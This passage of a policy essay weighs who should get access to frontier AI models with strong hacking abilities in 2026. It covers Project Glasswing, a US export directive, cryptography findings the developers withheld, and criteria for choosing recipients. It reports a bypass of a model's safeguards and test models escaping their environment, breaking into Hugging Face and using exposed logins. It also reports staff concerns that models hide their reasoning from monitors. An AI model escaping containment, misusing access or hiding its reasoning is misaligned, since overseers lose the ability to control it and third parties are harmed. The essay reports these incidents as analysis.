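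They also point out that cyberattacks already do great damage. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund reported that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017, and in 2022 a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Both predate the models at issue, so they show how much damage cyberattacks can do but not how much AI adds. Negotiated guarantees of access are only one part of the six-part strategy that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, which also includes continued investment in basic security.

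### Good tools or the very best?

Most of this evidence supports giving defenders good AI tools, but test results are mixed on whether they need the most capable model.

Small differences between models can have large effects. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, always did. A company that had tested its network with the older model might have concluded that the network was safe. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular also reports that the newer model did much better on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category.

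The institute saw something similar when it used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems. The most capable models linked several flaws into a route to data they should not have been able to reach. One route took five steps, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

But in the same exercise, every model found problems worth fixing. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* concludes that testing a system with any recent language model is likely to help its defenders.

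The consulting firm Booz Allen found that a model's advantage can also disappear. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* describes testing 18 models on a live network and using network traffic and system logs to score what they did. Only Claude Mythos completed the attack. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that a cheap harness, the software that directs a model and connects it to tools, then closed the gap. A defender or an attacker with an ordinary model and good engineers might therefore do as well as one with the best model, which makes it harder to rely on keeping the best model away from attackers.

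A flaw may stay open for months after a defender finds it, and attackers' models improve during that time. The defender therefore needs a model as good as the one attackers will have when the repair is finished. Any leading commercial model would be good enough to find the same flaws as attackers if they had only today's cheap open models.

The best argument for giving democratic states the most capable models is that defenders can use the strongest closed models to prepare before open models catch up. The AI Security Institute makes a version of this argument. That head start may be short. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the gap between closed and open models at about four months. An operator that takes six months to patch would finish after open models had caught up, even if it had the best closed model on the day of its release.

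The argument for access applies most clearly to organisations that look for unknown flaws in widely used software, such as manufacturers, large security companies and national cyber agencies. A small waterworks does not need Mythos 5 to find out that its controllers are exposed to the internet. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, attackers would benefit more from the same model, and defenders could fall behind even with full access.

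For some defenders, being allowed to use a model for their work matters more than having the newest one. A national cyber agency that subscribes to Fable 5 has one of the most capable models in the world, but cannot use it for much of its work because of the model's safeguards.

### Why an ally's weakness matters to the United States

The danger that one country's weak defences pose to another depends on the sector. Water systems are mostly local, and the attacks that disrupted American waterworks in the summer of 2026 did not force anyone in Canada to boil their water. Electricity grids and payment systems cross borders, and the IMF has warned that attacks on financial institutions could threaten financial stability.

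An industrial controller sold in thirty countries has the same software flaws in all of them, so the United States has a reason to help whichever company can fix them, wherever it is based. American plants use controllers made by European and Japanese manufacturers, such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric. If these manufacturers cannot get the best models because they are foreign, their American customers are less safe too.

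The same reasoning is a weaker argument for giving every allied government access. If Siemens finds and repairs a flaw, a Portuguese utility can install the patch without its government having used the model. Governments and local operators need their own access mainly to find problems unique to their systems, such as the configuration mistakes that the AI Security Institute found in its cloud. Those problems are less likely to spread to other countries, so the United States has less interest in fixing them. The case for access to find them depends more on the moral claim that people abroad deserve protection.

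### Why democracies?

The premises about danger do not depend on how a country chooses its government. Hospitals run on the same software under any form of government, and their patients are in as much danger when it fails. Woodward and Rogoyski write about "dependent states", a group that includes many non-democracies, and the Five Eyes agencies speak for an alliance. Neither argues that democracies in particular should have the models.

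Allies and democracies are also different groups. Switzerland is a democracy that belongs to no military alliance, while Qatar is a monarchy that is formally a major non-NATO ally of the United States. Whether Qatar or Switzerland has the stronger claim to access therefore depends on whether the argument is based on shared defence or democratic accountability.

The best reason to consider whether a state is democratic is the risk of misuse. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in a journalist's phone. In a democracy, courts, legislators and a free press have some chance of discovering such abuse, and voters can remove the government responsible. Autocratic governments face fewer of these checks.

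However, elections are a weak check on agencies that work in secret. American agencies tried Mythos Preview for espionage as well as defence, and other democracies' intelligence services would also find it useful. The risk of misuse may depend more on who uses a model, and under what conditions, than on the type of government. An electricity company in a non-democracy that uses a closed model under supervision could pose less risk than a democratic state's intelligence agency that uses the same model unsupervised.

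Democracies have a stronger claim based on accountability. If the power goes out in Estonia or Portugal, voters will blame their own government and can replace it, but they cannot vote out the US Commerce Secretary or Anthropic's board, whose decisions may have left that government without the tools to prevent the failure. Democratic governments therefore have a good reason to demand a say in how access is decided, though they could have that say without all receiving the most capable model. The argument also leaves open which governments count as democratic and who would judge.

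## The case for keeping access narrow

People who want to limit the most capable models to a small number of users mostly agree with supporters of wider access about the danger. They favour restriction because an attacker who gets hold of a model can exploit a vulnerability the same day the model finds it, while a defender must wait for a patch.

This argument is weak against the first few members of a programme and gets stronger as the programme grows, because each new member tends to add less protection but about as much risk, or more if its security is weaker. Microsoft can turn one finding into a patch that protects millions of machines. A hospital with the same model mostly protects itself, and it would have received Microsoft's patch anyway. But an intruder who takes over the hospital's account gets the same model as one who takes over Microsoft's.

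Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a one per cent chance per year of losing control of its access, independently of the others. With 50 members, about the size of Project Glasswing in April 2026, the chance that at least one loses control within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. With 200 members, the number Anthropic had accepted by June, it is about 87 per cent.

The calculation counts all losses equally, but stolen weights are a worse loss than a stolen login because a company can block the login and cannot recall the weights. Glasswing members have only logins, so adding members mainly adds the less serious risk.

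### Companies' reasons and the government's

A developer worries about what its customers will do with the model. At the start of September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This concern doesn't depend on nationality, so a careful Danish bank is a safer customer than a careless American one.

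Developers also want to stop competitors from copying their models. The main way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic apologised on 11 June after users learned that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to people suspected of trying to replicate its technology, as Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Silent limits are a particular problem for defenders, because an engineer who asks a model to check a system, and doesn't know that its answer was limited, may conclude that the system is sound.

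The US government cares about nationality. Ferren writes that after Mythos Preview appeared, the White House saw a chance for American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. In September, a senior official gave a similar reason for testing models before the British did.

President Trump described the American lead more bluntly in an Axios interview quoted in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026): "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot." He added that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially". The American lead explains why allies need American models, but it is not a security reason for withholding them.

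On 8 December, the National Security Agency said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" the AI companies' technology and people, and that working with the agency would ensure the technology "stays secure and can be developed at full speed with confidence" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). This threat is a reason to guard the companies' offices and servers, but it does not settle which customers they should accept.

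The government's best argument is that a leak to an adversary would close the window early. Ferren accepts that the window exists but thinks it is a reason to widen access, since more defenders would fix more flaws before it closes. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the faster repairs from adding a defender outweigh the added risk of a leak. That depends on whether the defender can act on the findings. An office with no one to do this would only add risk, but a foreign manufacturer whose controllers run American plants would speed up repairs.

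### The safeguard bypass of June 2026

Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the national security concern. The fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

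The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and the letter followed within about 24 hours, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published by the defence site War on the Rocks. Rasser says it remains unclear whether any third party validated the findings.

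Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was, saying the technique was narrow and had revealed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about these, and that they were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Outsiders cannot tell which side was right without the technical details.

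Even on Sacks's account, the order did not fit the problem. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is a reason to stop selling Fable 5 to the public until its maker repairs them. It is little reason to restrict Mythos 5, which was never on public sale. The order also formally applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same technique. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

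The episode gives some support to those who favour restriction. The 18-day withdrawal gave Anthropic time to repair the safeguards before Fable 5 went back on sale. The bypass also showed that a company's safeguards can fail soon after release, and governments that rely on them have to plan for that.

### Leaks, theft and copying

Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos itself through an outside vendor in April 2026, within weeks of the model's announcement. Ferren lists unauthorised access to restricted models and the bypass as the two developments that reportedly turned the White House towards tighter controls. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* relays a claim that officials were worried about access by a China-linked group, but describes the underlying claims as unconfirmed.

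The April incident is better evidence for narrow access than the bypass is, because it involved the restricted model. But it happened when Project Glasswing had only about 50 members, so a short list was not enough to prevent it. Suppliers and contractors can have access too, so a programme with 50 members may have many more than 50 points of entry. Its security depends on how well the company checks and monitors each one.

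Keeping the list of trusted defenders short is less effective against copying. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but Ferren calls it stealing, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build a competitor.

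Reuters reported in November that one US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In either case, a company that wants to copy a model needs many of its answers, which it can get through ordinary commercial accounts. Keeping a Norwegian grid operator out of Project Glasswing would do little to stop this while anyone with a credit card can question Fable 5. To stop distillation by restricting access, developers would have to limit the public sales they make their money from.

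Spies can also target the developer directly. In a case reported in October, prosecutors alleged that a former OpenAI employee had placed a recording device in an executive conference room, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure*. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the case to competition in AI. If the allegation is true, rivals or their agents may not need a customer's account. Better security inside the companies would help however many customers they have.

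### Allied intelligence services

Friendly governments sometimes spy on each other. An allied government with access to Mythos 5 could use it to look for flaws in American software and keep them secret for its intelligence service to use. The flaws would stay unpatched, and any other country that discovered them could use them too. The US government has reason to take this possibility seriously, since its own agencies tried Mythos Preview for spying.

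The risk is greatest where a national cyber agency is part of an intelligence service, as Britain's is. One safeguard would be to make access conditional on reporting flaws to the software's maker. A closed model's owner can see what its users ask for, which could help it check that they comply. An ally might object to an American company watching its security work, but it could still accept those terms for civilian infrastructure.

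The argument also applies to the United States. If the danger is that an intelligence service will hoard software flaws, European users have the same complaint about the NSA. A rule that lets only one country's spies use the model protects that country's advantage but does not necessarily make the software safer.

### Test models that broke out

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its test environment in July 2026, before its release, and that an OpenAI agent in testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, adds that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days, targeted a customer of another AI company, and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly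 available services. It also refers to incidents at Anthropic. Lieu, a Democrat, had introduced a bill with Republican Nathaniel Moran to create a government kill switch, so the article is advocacy, but it draws on the companies' own disclosures.

OpenAI said in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If a leading developer can lose control of a model in its own test environment, a regulator or power company running one with its safeguards off might do worse. This is a good argument for limiting the number of places that run such tests and requiring strong isolation at each.

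But no outside customer caused these incidents. The models broke out before release, when access was as narrow as it could be. Restricting who may use a model does not reduce the danger it poses while its developer is testing it. The first organisation harmed had no say in whether the test took place.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Their main worry was that the models had become hard to contain or control and were getting better at hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them, which would be a problem even if the customer were trustworthy.

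OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said it was responsible for training and its own use of models as well as release. The events of July support Anthropic on this point.

A developer that kept its best model internal could still help protect infrastructure. It could use the model to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the manufacturers, who could fix them without access to the model. It would still miss mistakes in how a power company has set up its own network. Proponents of narrow access also tend to overlook the risk of theft. If someone stole the model, outside defenders would have had no chance to prepare for attacks that use it.

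### Withheld findings in cryptography

The companies have also begun to withhold some of their models' findings. The most important case is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and lets a bank or power station check who sent an instruction.

Anthropic at first published its findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, released in July 2026, described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published further results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some quantum-resistant encryption.

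In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected, and both companies urged everyone to move to them.

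The New York Times had reported two days earlier that the NSA wanted more than secrecy. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account that, some weeks before the report, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing down advances in technology, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

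Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and that affected users may need time to respond. But she rejects the pause because she thinks slowing research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, since nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. The companies, which cite her argument in their statement, also have an interest in continuing the research.

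The discovery itself supports her argument. Two companies found weaknesses separately while testing their models, which suggests that a third developer with a similar model could find them too. A pause at two American companies would then delay only those two.

The case for withholding the method is much stronger. Replacing cryptography across an economy takes years, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, expect to finish with their own systems in the first half of 2027. In a notice quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Moving to a new standard does not protect messages already recorded, so publishing a working method could do irreversible damage. Defenders also lose less from this secrecy than from being refused a model, because they can switch to the new standards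 without knowing how the attack on the old ones works.

They do need to know which systems to replace first, however. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. As a result, Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, people online speculated that major encryption systems were already broken and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed but could not share all the details. He advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. A utility without such a briefing had to plan its replacements from a social media post. The government could have published a ranked list of systems to replace while keeping the mathematics secret.

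### Objections to restriction and objections to the way it happened

Critics of the June directive often complain both that the United States should not have restricted the models and that it did so suddenly and without explanation.

Ferren makes the first complaint in the most detail. He wants as many defenders as possible to have the tools, even if some malicious users get them too, and compares this with open-source software and with schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws. The comparison is limited because a paid researcher reports one flaw to a company that can fix it, while a leaked model could give an attacker many flaws that nobody has reported. Ferren himself would restrict China's access to advanced chips, and he accepts that companies and the government will sometimes need to limit capabilities.

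After Commerce lifted the controls, CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the ban had been irrelevant. It said that the added risk was hypothetical and officials had overstated it, and that the underlying problem was commercial software full of exploitable flaws. The point about software still holds, but the claim about risk is much less convincing since the Zero Energy test and the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. Even so, a ban on two expensive models would not have taken away the cheaper tools those attackers were using.

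In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, Reinsch compares competition with China to a marathon, in which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and prefers running faster. This is sensible advice for competing, but it does not deal with theft, because a country that develops better models also has more for others to steal.

The second complaint is compatible with strict limits. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible legal basis for at least some controls, but objects to an order without standards and wants Congress to set them. Chatham House calls the administration's approach volatile and thinks it undermines global AI safety. Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needs a fair process, and proposes a review agency with emergency powers set out in law. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments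 should be able to block a model that independent assessment shows to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

That protection mattered because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on military uses of its models, and in June the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the export order. When Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. Ten days later the public learned that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that the order was motivated only by a grudge against Anthropic. Rasser says his argument does not depend on the government's motives.

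Officials can reasonably reply that some threats leave no time for a hearing, and that explaining a bypass in public would teach people to use it. Rasser's emergency powers would address the first problem. To avoid the second, the government could have given Anthropic the details in confidence and warned allied cyber agencies that the models were about to go offline, without describing the technique to them.

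A better process would satisfy only some of the critics. If Washington published a clear rule reserving the strongest models for American organisations, and applied it consistently with months of notice, most of the second complaint would disappear. A Portuguese grid operator could then plan to work without Mythos 5, but it still would not have the model.

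## The case against letting a few companies or one government choose

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, and by July 2026 the White House was reportedly deciding who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some critics would accept very tight limits on access if somebody else set them, or if Anthropic and Washington set them openly. Others are more concerned about who is left without access than about who decides.

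### The complaints and who makes them

Project Glasswing was invitation-only, according to the banking news site Tearsheet, so an organisation that was not invited had no refusal to appeal. Digital Today reported that Anthropic came closest to publishing a criterion in June, when it said that an attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This describes the organisations Anthropic accepted but does not explain how it chose between them and others that would also qualify.

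Some security researchers with access told RUSI or said publicly that they did not understand what kind of access the developers' schemes gave them, or how far they could go in testing a model. Outsiders had to piece together who belonged to the schemes. In late April, JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic had confirmed, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), although four others reportedly had the model too.

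Officials outside the United States complained that American firms got access first. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, suggested that all relevant institutions, not only a select group of big American corporations, should have Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reported that euro-area finance ministers demanded access after discovering that no EU institution could see what the model was finding.

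Nagel was worried about competition as well as security. A European bank without the model might leave a security flaw unfixed. Even if it were never attacked, it might lose business to an American rival that can advertise better protection. techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that some banks without access asked whether JPMorganChase had gained an advantage.

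The June expansion partly addressed this complaint. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that a source told the Financial Times the new members' countries included Germany, France, Italy, Japan, India and nine others, all "friendly to the U.S." None of the fourteen is in Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia, and only India is not a high-income country. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic said there were more than fifteen countries.

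*The Glasswing Trilogy*, a paper on what the programme means for Latin America, objects that a private American company decides which nations get the technology. It also says that no Latin American organisation was among the first 50 or so members, though outsiders could not check this because Anthropic had left about 40 of them unnamed.

Attackers may target regions with weak defences, and emerging economies often have less money to spend on protection, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026). The fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that advanced economies had to find a way to help, because the global financial system is too interconnected to tolerate weak links. She also told governments to budget for patching. Even with access to the model, a poor country could be unable to pay for this.

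Small organisations in rich countries have a similar complaint. In a letter of 3 June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the US Treasury of responding to Mythos only by meeting the heads of big banks and asking Anthropic for access. She wrote that the administration was meanwhile loosening bank supervision and had cut CISA's workforce by almost a third. CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws, a service that a small lender probably needs more than JPMorganChase does.

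Price is another obstacle for small lenders, according to AllMind's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, which puts it at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A token is a fragment of a word or of code. At those rates, a search that read 200 million tokens and wrote 20 million would cost $7,500. Many small banks could afford that once, but they would also have to pay people to check and repair what the model found. Anthropic's free credits went to Glasswing members, which include some of the world's richest companies.

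Developers can gain commercially from exclusivity too. RUSI argues that a company that gives the US government early access may gain an advantage in public contracts and a barrier against competitors. Some people also saw the restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced its plans for a stock market listing in the same week that it expanded the programme. The timing does not show that Anthropic restricted Mythos for money, since a company that acted purely for safety would also have profited from the attention. That profit is one reason to want someone without a stake to check the company's choices.

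### When access becomes a security matter

In RUSI's analysis, Louise Marie Hurel describes these events as securitisation. Security scholars use the term for recasting an issue as an existential threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. Governments then settle the issue with less debate and disclosure than usual. Hurel sees signs of this in the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, and in the American centre's new focus on national security.

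Companies restricted models before governments did. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages and shared it with selected partners because it feared people would use the model for disinformation. Hurel therefore sees Project Glasswing as consolidating an existing practice. In the executive order of June 2026, the US government also claimed the right to see a model first.

She expects three consequences, and the first is fragmentation. Each company invents its own tiers and each government asks for access on a different basis, so "trusted partner" has no agreed technical meaning. A power company that has passed OpenAI's checks may have to start again with Anthropic.

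Exclusion affects every country except the United States. Hurel thinks it will push some of them to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones. Her third consequence is capture. She is worried about a government controlling the companies, although the term usually refers to an industry controlling its regulator. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with Washington alone. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had just labelled a supply chain risk, was in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request. A common standard would give a company firmer grounds for resisting such pressure, although the pressure would remain.

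Calling something securitisation does not show that the threat is exaggerated. Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, and the results of the Zero Energy test in December strengthened that case. Her argument is more useful for deciding what needs to be secret. A way around a model's safeguards has to stay secret, but attackers would learn very little from a published rule for choosing partners.

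Hurel would apply familiar information-security principles to governments as well as companies. Each user would get only the access needed for the task, for a limited time and in proportion to the risk. She asks whether the executive order's 30-day preview is the minimum that a cyber review requires or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The government has not published an answer.

### Access as leverage

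In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states use their position in global networks against others, which they called "weaponised interdependence". International payments and internet traffic pass through a few hubs, and a state that controls a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what they send (the panopticon effect).

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. In their view, the June directive closed a chokepoint. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did. The order bound the models' supplier, so buying Fable 5 through a second American company gave them no protection.

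Closed models create a panopticon effect because a grid operator that uses one to search its network for flaws sends details of its weakest points to a company under American jurisdiction. Monitoring could stop an allied intelligence service from hoarding flaws, but it could also reveal that ally's vulnerabilities to the United States.

A state that controls access can also restore it selectively. Woodward and Rogoyski warn of "alignment diplomacy", in which dependent states accept conditions such as limits on technology cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates accepted such conditions in its AI partnership with the United States. According to Chatham House, a country might offer an American or Chinese developer public data, energy or preferential treatment, but none of these would guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

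The June directive is weak evidence that Washington was using access to coerce its allies. It cut off Americans too, and no public account describes the US government demanding anything from an ally in return for lifting it. The Emirati agreement is better evidence that Washington expects something in return for access, although much of it concerned chips and data centres, and the Emirates wanted the deal. Even a voluntary bargain can be unfair to third parties, because a poor democracy may have nothing to trade even if it faces the same attackers as a country with cheap energy and billions to invest.

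Publishing the rules for access does not remove the leverage of whoever sets them. The Biden administration's export framework of January 2025 openly sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were in the capped group. They could at least see where they stood and object. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

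American developers also depend on foreign customers, so a long cut-off would be expensive for the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski think this gives dependent states some protection, though the June directive showed that a government can override its companies' commercial interests.

### If a laboratory tried to protect democracy

A developer might respond to these complaints by committing to choose recipients in the way that best protects democracy. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer some support for this. They ask companies to avoid contributing to human rights abuses and to investigate the harm their business might do, even when someone else would commit the abuse.

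A developer that knowingly supplied a model for use against a country's courts or opposition would arguably be complicit. The principles do not mention democratic resilience, but the harms they cover plausibly include helping to bring about a coup. But they are not binding law, and are more useful for deciding whom to refuse than whom to serve first.

The developer would then have to decide which states are democratic enough. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, classed India as an "electoral autocracy" in its 2021 report. Freedom House, an American organisation that does similar work, still counted India as an electoral democracy that year, though only "partly free". The developer's choice of rating would therefore determine whether the people who defend infrastructure serving 1.4 billion people got access, and someone would have to hear India's objection if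 they did not.

Choosing is harder still when a government is contested. In 2019 two men claimed to be president of Venezuela, and more than fifty countries recognised the one who did not control the state. A developer following its principle would have had to take a side or stay out. Giving the model to the recognised leader would have done little for the power stations his rival ran, while giving it to the rival would have armed an autocrat. Staying out would have left the country's hospitals and grid without help, and that too could have affected who won. American governments and companies have a bad history of deciding who governs other countries, and few people would want Anthropic to continue it.

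The developer would also have to decide when a close ally had stopped being a democracy, for example if its government began to jail judges and close newspapers. Political scientists disagree about this even years afterwards, and the developer would have to judge it as it happened. Cutting off access early would insult an elected government and expose its citizens to attacks on infrastructure, while waiting could leave the model with a government that was using it against its critics.

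The choice could also endanger a recipient. Russia or China might threaten a smaller democracy to make it share its access. The developer could close the account if it found out, but that would punish the country under threat.

The simpler principle of doing no harm and serving "credible defenders" first has the same problem, because people disagree about who those defenders are. An American developer may think first of companies whose software Americans use, while a citizen of a country that fears a cyberattack on its government may think first of the national cyber agency.

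These are political judgements about other people's governments, and no private company has the standing to make them. A company's staff answer to its managers and shareholders. This is a strong objection to letting a developer be the final judge, but a developer with a dangerous model still has to decide who can use it, and giving access to everyone or to no one would also have political effects.

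Letting the US government choose would solve the problem of accountability mainly for Americans, who can vote that government out. States have a recognised right to control exports from their territory, so the US government has more authority than Anthropic to refuse access. But that right does not make it an impartial judge between an Estonian grid operator and a Brazilian one, and it represents neither operator's customers.

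### An invented contest for two places

The choice is difficult even when every applicant is respectable. In this invented example, a developer has two places left in a programme for a model like Mythos 5, and four organisations want them.

- A US bank has 60 million customers and already buys the developer's products. Its security team is large, but last year a contractor leaked some of its passwords.
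- An EU agency has been negotiating for months. It has skilled testers and a secure laboratory, and it advises countries with 450 million inhabitants, but it runs no essential services.
- A Baltic grid operator supplies 1.5 million people. Hostile hackers probe its network every day, and its twelve security engineers keep an isolated copy of the control system for testing.
- A water utility in a lower-income democracy supplies 40,000 people. Anyone on the internet can reach its pumps, and it employs one technician.

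The table ranks them from 1, the strongest claim, to 4.

| Criterion | US bank | EU agency | Baltic grid | Water utility | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing relationship | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Bank and agency |
| People served directly | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Bank and grid |
| Exposure to attack | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Grid and water utility |
| Ability to use the model safely | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Agency and grid |

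Each criterion produces a different pair. Suppose the developer ignores existing relationships, which are weak evidence of who needs protection, and adds up the other three ranks. It would then choose the grid operator, which scores 6, and the bank, which scores 7. If it counted exposure twice, the water utility would replace the bank.

The ranking also depends on how the developer defines "people served". If it counts the 450 million people in the countries the EU agency advises, the agency comes first on that criterion and everyone else moves down. With the three criteria weighted equally, the agency then scores 6, the grid operator 7 and the bank 8, so the bank loses its place although nothing about it has changed.

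A developer could publish four sensible criteria and still pick almost any pair of applicants it liked by adjusting the weight of each criterion afterwards. To constrain its choice, it would have to publish each criterion's definition and weight before it saw the applications.

The water utility's case also shows why need alone is a poor guide to who should get the model, though it is a better guide to who should get help. The utility's exposure gives it the strongest claim, but its one technician could not check and repair hundreds of flaws while keeping the login secure. It would gain more from taking its pumps off the internet and having someone else search its systems.

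None of the four would clearly meet the 100-million-person test that Anthropic described in June. The company that makes the controllers for both the grid operator and the water utility might meet it, and giving that company access could protect both.

### Replies to the critics

The programmes' organisers can reply that someone had to act quickly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote that restricting Mythos to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". In April no public body was ready to choose the recipients. Georgieva pointed out that there is no world cybersecurity organisation and found it hard to imagine one in the current political climate. If Anthropic had waited for an international agreement, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation would also have had to wait for access.

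This justifies April's choices much better than September's. Anthropic had five months to publish its criteria, give reasons to organisations it turned down, and let someone outside the company review the decisions, none of which required a treaty. Hurel acknowledges that standards bodies are slow, and suggests agreeing on minimum disclosure and a shared vocabulary before formal standards.

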